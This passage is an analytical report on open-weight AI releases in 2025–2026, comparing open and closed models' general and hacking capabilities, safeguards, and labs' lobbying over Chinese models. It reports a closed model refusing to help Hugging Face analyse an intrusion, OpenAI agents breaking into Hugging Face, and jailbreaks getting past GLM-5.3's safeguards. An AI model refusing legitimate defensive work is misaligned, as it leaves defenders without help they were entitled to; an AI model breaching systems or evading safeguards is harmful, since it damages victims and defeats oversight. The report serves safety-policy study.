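The larger weakness is that Meta's announcement doesn't mention hostile fine-tuning. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a notice from the developers of the model-building toolkit PyTorch, the weights are those of Muse Spark 1.2, as Lambert had guessed. They came with tools for further training, including reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI had used to remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals.

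*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance to explain Meta's choices, which included keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed. No open-weight model matched Muse Wonder in Lambert's ranking, so a lab that applied only a danger threshold and a lab that looked only at rivals could both have decided to keep it closed.

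Amazon did compare Ergo with six rival models in December, but only on software and scientific work.

| Open-weight release | What the developer reported | What it compared the model with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | How well people planned attacks with the model's help | People who had only the internet |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biology and hacking scores after hostile training | OpenAI's High threshold, o3 and, for biology, three open-weight rivals |
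| Muse Glimmer 30B, August 2026 | Levels of risk, including chemical and biological | Meta's scale of risk |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | A safety evaluation and extra safety training | Meta's thresholds for release |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Scores for software and scientific work | Six rival models, for usefulness |

The entry for Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model, comes from its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

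Governments have begun to compare new models with those already public, a comparison most developers leave out. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

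Kimi K3 therefore closed about a third of the gap between the best earlier open-weight model and the best American models. If Moonshot had asked, as OpenAI did, whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do, it would have had difficulty answering no for cyberattacks. So this kind of comparison can weigh against a release, at least when someone other than the developer makes it.

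## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

OpenAI tested rivals' models before concluding that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already public. Developers often make such claims without measurements, relying on a general impression that open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones. Researchers check that impression by measuring the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months.

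### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. He measured the lag for each open-weight release as the number of days from when a closed model on public sale had first scored at least as high to when the weights came out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December nobody had published better weights, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

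Counting back from Raschka's other figures leads each time to the launch of a leading closed model:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag in days | Counting back gives | Closed model launched that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 12 September 2024 | First version of o1 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
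| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 | 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That would make their real lead longer, but it wouldn't affect the argument that the capability was already public, because people outside a company can't use its private models.

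Even when the lag is short, the gap in ability can be large if closed models are improving quickly. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar example from another Artificial Analysis index. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

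The lag behind closed models shows how long people have been able to buy a capability from a company that controls access to it. Comparing a new model with the best earlier open-weight model shows whether people could already download that capability. For example, when Amazon published Ergo, it scored 323, 14 points below K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for almost four weeks. Amazon could truthfully have said that a model with better general ability was already publicly available.

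### Why the estimates differ

Raschka's figures give the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. If a new open-weight leader appears every 60 days and is 64 days behind when it arrives, the lag grows to 124 days before the next release and averages 94 days.

Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its own index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. In October 2025, it had put the average lag at three months for the period since January 2023.

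The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models are level. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the 5% rule, an open model can count as level with a closed model that scored slightly higher. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

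Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI uses test results to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two scores, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

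Some of the tests show almost no gap, and others show a wide one:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro, % | Opus 4.6, % | GPT-5.5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
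| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only to a few outsiders | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

Every strong model scores near the top on the science and mathematics tests, so those scores can't separate them. On the two tests whose questions developers could not easily have trained on, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points. Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests their developers may tune them harder for the public ones. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark of Anthropic suspected that Kimi K3 had been tuned this way and called it "benchmaxxing". Clark works for a competitor, but CAISI had chosen all its tests before it saw any results, so it is unlikely to have reported selectively. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI has not published it.

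Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models vary by method. It was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Zhipu had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimates in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fitted trends to data from METR, which measures how long tasks would take a person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one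 can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one should manage about seven hours.

Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's averages give some reason for doubt, since they show the lag growing slightly.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
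| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| Raschka, on release day | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, daily average | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, public and private tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, public and private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

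These differences affect the argument that a capability was already public. If public models are really eight months behind rather than two, a lab that publishes something close to the frontier adds more to what is publicly available than it thinks. A lab that takes a rival's published scores at face value will tend to underestimate how much it is adding.

### The lag in hacking

A general index can't show whether a particular dangerous skill is public. CAISI (2025) tested both R1 and GPT-5, which came out seven months later. R1 scored nearly as high as GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (87.5% to 89.8%), but far lower on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (16.7% to 73.5%). A developer would therefore have been wrong to cite R1 in 2025 as evidence that strong hacking skills were already public.

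In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

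In the other kind of test, a model has to attack a whole simulated company network without help. On the 32-step network called "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was behind the frontier in hacking even when it was new. AISI's summary gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025. The newer range slightly understates the lag for V4 Pro, whose results on the network fit CAISI's estimate of eight months better.

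AISI made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability seen with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

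An early indication of the gap came from tests of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI ran a few days before Moonshot published the weights. On the attack test "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly sold closed models had already done this, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

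K3 did much worse at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. ExploitBench tests this on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 never did. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models on exploits, compared with a third on the simulated network.

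Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, so they called the assessment preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 moved the open-weight frontier forward again a few weeks later. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Another study, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to build working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases that still had the flaws, at roughly $1,000 each.

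### The same score with and without safeguards

AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the company's outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Customers get versions with those safeguards on, so the finding that closed models could fully exploit 20 of 41 flaws doesn't mean that a criminal who bought access could get 20 working exploits from them.

In an example with invented figures, a closed model can write half of the exploits a criminal wants, but its filters let through only 2% of his requests, so he gets 1% of the exploits. An open-weight model can write only 30% of them, but nothing blocks his requests, so he gets all 30%. The open model is well behind in ability but gives him 30 times as many exploits. He can also retry as often as he likes, whereas the closed model's developer may notice repeated attempts and close his account.

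GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty plainly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it. It refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an exploit over many steps but state no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI regards these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can also remove its refusals. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's narrow tasks, the testers asked again.

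Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Independent evaluators found that its dual-use abilities, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, were similar to those of leading closed models, but that it refused fewer requests. It therefore offered something new to people whom a closed model would have turned away, even though its scores would resemble those of models already available.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both could build complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. Anthropic sells closed models and chose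 the techniques, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. However, CAISI's and AISI's findings about earlier open models make the general result believable.

Open weights help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article found this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week the way ransomware gangs can.

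The models also differ in price. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI used advertised prices, and people who run the models elsewhere may pay more or less. Still, an attacker would need far less money to try thousands of targets with V4 Pro than with Opus 4.5.

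Developers can also weaken specific skills before they publish a model. Moonshot did not hold K3.1 Pro back after the findings about K3. But when it introduced the model in October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of measuring and cutting the model's exploit-writing unusually frank for a launch announcement, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were out. If the cuts worked, K3.1 Pro made less hacking skill public than its 64-day lag in general ability suggests, though attackers may be able to train some of that skill back in.

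### Releases behind, level with and ahead of the open frontier

Developers can most easily argue that a capability was already public if a stronger open-weight model is already out. Muse Spark Open and Beam were in that position in October 2026, at least for the software skills that Amazon tested. But the models have to be compared on the same hardware. According to Mozilla, the best open model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on an Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year. The lag for someone with one such chip may therefore be much longer than four months.

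The claim that a model's capabilities were already public is less secure when the model is level with the best open weights overall, because it may be ahead in one field. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss scored 140.8. Its open rivals at the time were Kimi K2 at 140.6, the May 2025 update of R1 at 142.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking at 145.8. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that similar models were already public, but OpenAI made the comparison only for biology, and hacking might have looked different. In CAISI's later tests, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, a hacking test, and the updated R1 solved 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking test, the scores were 42.2% and 36.0%. CAISI's table doesn't include the original Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so one of them may have matched gpt-oss. If neither did, OpenAI could not have said that the hacking ability of gpt-oss was already public.

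R1 was ahead of earlier open-weight models in January 2025, as K3 and GLM-5.3 were at hacking in the summer of 2026. The developer of such a model can't truthfully claim that people could already download something as good. It can point to closed models, but that argument holds only for users those models would have served anyway.

A developer can also argue that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. With lags of a few months, this forecast will often be correct. K3's lead in hacking over other open-weight models lasted about a month before GLM-5.3 overtook it. But that month matters to defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Between the two, according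 to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Every developer that publishes a month early because a rival will do it anyway shortens this preparation time, and if all developers reason this way, the rival's release comes sooner too.

Zhipu itself treated GLM-5.3's hacking ability as new. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Fasano and colleagues got past those controls a month later, so the delay probably helped more by giving defenders time than by making the model safer.

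## What insiders, executives and lobbying reveal about motive

Researchers can test a lab's claim about what was already public by measuring the lag, but only the people involved can explain why the lab released its model. Most of them stood to gain from the account they gave, so their testimony is most credible where it went against their interests.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing a new model from months to days, according to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the newspaper reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3, and that insiders said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

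Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays more of the testimony. One person said testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them. Another, familiar with the o3 tests, said that because demand had grown, "they want it out faster". Testers have an interest in getting more time and money for testing, but they knew the schedule at first hand, and people who speak to the press about their employer or client take a risk.

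OpenAI answered that it had automated many tests and now worked faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be true of routine tests. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to test how much they could help with, for example, biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker ones. Automation doesn't explain that gap. Four months later, OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning thoroughly on gpt-oss.

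In these accounts, OpenAI did not defend the shorter tests by arguing that rivals had released models without incident, as a lab that had learned from R1 might have. Insiders blamed competition, but OpenAI was already rushing before R1. Windows Central cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests.

### Releases without a safety report

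Outsiders can rarely see how long a lab tested a model, but they can see when it published the results.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| deep research, OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | It had tested before launch, and tested more before widening access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 25 March 2025 | Six pages after three weeks, a longer report in late June | Its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" |
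| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | Dated 20 August | At first, nothing in answer to Fortune's questions |
| Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI | July 2026 | None at launch | Not known |

A late safety report doesn't prove that the tests were late. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had done its safety tests before selling the agent to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, confirmed that OpenAI had described some of that testing when asked. Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention safety, and Google did not reply to Transformer's questions. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August 2025 of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that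 outside testers, including Britain's AISI, had examined the model.

xAI drew the sharpest criticism. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without a report "reckless", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI used DeepSeek for comparison, and Futurism quoted his remark that even R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. When the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared, xAI wrote in it that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". A company that describes its model that way can't also excuse a missing report by saying that others had already published something as capable.

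OpenAI's reason for giving GPT-4.1 no safety report resembles the "already out there" argument, though it compared the model with its own products, not a rival's. It said that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many tests. An earlier commitment by the labs made this easy. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House safety reports only for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that promise, a lab that only caught up with a rival owed no report, however dangerous both models were. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell under the promise because Google had advertised it as better than its competitors.

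The practice continued into 2026. Forkast reported that SpaceXAI, the new name on the Grok models, released Grok 4.5 that July without any safety results, while OpenAI had published a detailed report on GPT-5.6.

### What executives and staff said about competition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described competitive pressure most plainly. Anthropic hesitated to release a chatbot in 2022 and let OpenAI go first with ChatGPT. In a Wired interview, which Transformer quoted in March 2025, Amodei said the delay had been costly and was probably right, but was "not sustainable". If competitors released better models while Anthropic waited, he said, "We're just going to lose and stop existing as a company." The admission is more believable because it hurts Anthropic's image as the careful lab. It also makes the company's decisions to hold models back in 2026 more striking.

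On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs made a similar point in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 1,324 signatures and summarised the signatories' worry as intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had also said that OpenAI might have to "pace the rate of AI development". He said this after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so an accident at his own company, not a rival's release, had raised his estimate of the danger.

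These people gave up little by signing, because they asked for a way to slow everyone down rather than offering to slow down alone. But it is hard to see what they gained by saying competition was pushing them to go faster than they thought wise.

### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek

Amodei also gave the clearest example of a lab examining a rival's model and becoming more worried. In February 2025 he told the ChinaTalk podcast that Anthropic had run its national security tests on DeepSeek's models. The tests check whether a model will give out information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because nothing stopped it from answering.

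This finding was mainly about missing safeguards. Amodei added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. R1 had not much changed his view of the competition, since Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable lab for over a year.

He concluded that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to China. If American labs were two years ahead, they could spend six months of that lead on making their models safe. If the two countries were level, each would have reason to keep racing. This is the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with export controls as a way to widen the leader's margin.

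The policy would also have held back a competitor. Chinese commentators noticed, and ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated one who warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". In Amodei's favour, he said the models were not yet dangerous, which someone who only wanted to alarm people would hardly have done. Others also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, including DeepSeek in its own tests of R1. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that in later CAISI tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud.

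A former State Department official who had led its diplomacy on AI wrote that article. He reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. A credible public finding breaks an information cascade, but labs deciding on their own releases that spring did not have this one. He favours restricting Chinese models, so the delay helps his case for a better-funded testing agency, but he was also describing a failure he saw from inside.

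### The dispute over Chinese models after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 at $15 per million output tokens, when Anthropic was charging $50 for Fable 5. Within days, officials in Washington were again discussing whether to restrict Chinese models.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described earlier attempts to restrict Chinese models. It reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American users who had no licence. The White House considered an order making American companies liable for security breaches in the Chinese models they hosted. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI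 labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Axios that excellent open models should be used wherever they come from. He was frank about his interest, saying that more use of AI means "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI, Jensen Huang says open-source models*).

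On 24 July Huang shared an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Meta and many other companies. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them after release. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. In an example from shortly before the letter, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the break-in only after a closed American model had refused to analyse the intrusion, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

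The signatories used the claim that the capability was already public to argue for wider access. They did not say that any particular release was harmless, and they offered no measurements. Just Security also quotes an industry appeal for continued access to open models "already available worldwide". That phrase is not in Microsoft's text and probably comes from a separate letter.

Google and OpenAI first stayed out but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not. On 27 July Amodei published a response on Anthropic's website saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety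 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A later report, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, named the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries as the officials debating a response. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.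 OpenAI replied that open and closed models both had a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment.

After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for testing new models, finished in early August, asks companies to submit closed models voluntarily before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly does not cover released open models, and that the question of Chinese models was unresolved. The quarrel continued, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

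### Who stood to gain

| Party | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against a ban | More models in use means more chips sold |
| Microsoft and Google | Signed the letter | Both sell access to open models |
| Replit, a coding platform | Signed the letter | Buys models, and cheap ones push prices down |
| OpenAI | Signed late, and reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese models | Cheap rivals threaten its prices, but it also dislikes government control of releases |
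| Anthropic | Did not sign, opposed a ban, wanted chip controls and testing | Cheap rivals threaten its prices |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, concluded that everyone speaking against a ban had a business reason to prevent it. The business reasons for supporting one were at least as strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public and a cheap substitute for their products had come at a particularly bad time. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

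The lobbying reports need the same scrutiny. The New York Times relied on unnamed officials and industry figures, and it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. But Axios' source had separately described labs proposing bans. The denials are narrow. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Axios that he personally had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration. Amodei denied advocating a ban on open weights, but that does not rule out asking for sanctions on particular companies for distillation. Just Security's article against a ban suggests that such sanctions could have nearly the same result, since the government could bar a Chinese model on an unproven accusation of copying.

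Public lobbying figures don't settle the question of motive, because they cover many subjects, from export controls to government purchasing. AI Directory, citing lobbying filings, reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000.

A better guide to a company's motive is whether it asked for rules that would also bind itself. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic would have had to obey the stronger version, so its concern about safety is probably not just a pretext. But a rich company with closed models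 can pass such tests more easily than a small one with open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### Can a lab hold both views?

OpenAI has come closest to taking both sides of the argument. In August 2025 it defended the release of gpt-oss partly by pointing to rivals' open models, including Kimi K2. A year later, if the New York Times was right, OpenAI was asking the government to restrict Chinese open models, including K2's successor.

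A lab can consistently call a rival's model dangerous and say that its own release adds little, because the first claim is about total risk and the second is about marginal risk. The clause on rivals in OpenAI's safety framework applies only if the rival's model is dangerous. Circumstances had also changed, since OpenAI had judged gpt-oss to be below its High threshold and the open models of 2026 were much better at hacking. A lab may also think that a closed model with monitoring is safe to sell but that open weights with the same ability are not safe to release.

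But the lab must then apply the same baseline to everybody. In the earlier hospital example, the rival's model added one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack and the second lab's model added 0.4, so the rival's release was two and a half times as harmful. If the second lab blames its rival for the total risk of 4% but counts only the 0.4 points it added itself, the rival looks ten times as harmful. A lab that does this is using marginal risk as an excuse. A Chinese rival would be equally entitled to the argument, since Amodei wrote that, for misuse, it doesn't matter where open weights come from.

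If a lab's release is nearly harmless because criminals can already download other public weights, then forbidding American companies to use those public weights removes almost none of the danger, since criminals would still have them. Someone who makes this argument should therefore prefer measures that take effect before a model is published, such as the universal testing Amodei proposed. A ban on use makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws in the models, or against competition.

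On this reasoning, Anthropic's public position is fairly coherent and has been stable. In February 2025 Amodei had already called the question of open weights mostly "a red herring" and said that a model's power was what mattered. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it never published the details of the national framework it wanted. Under the test OpenAI had applied to gpt-oss, Kimi K3's greater hacking ability than earlier open models was a reason to worry about its release. But the weights were public by 27 July, and no restriction on American customers could reverse that.
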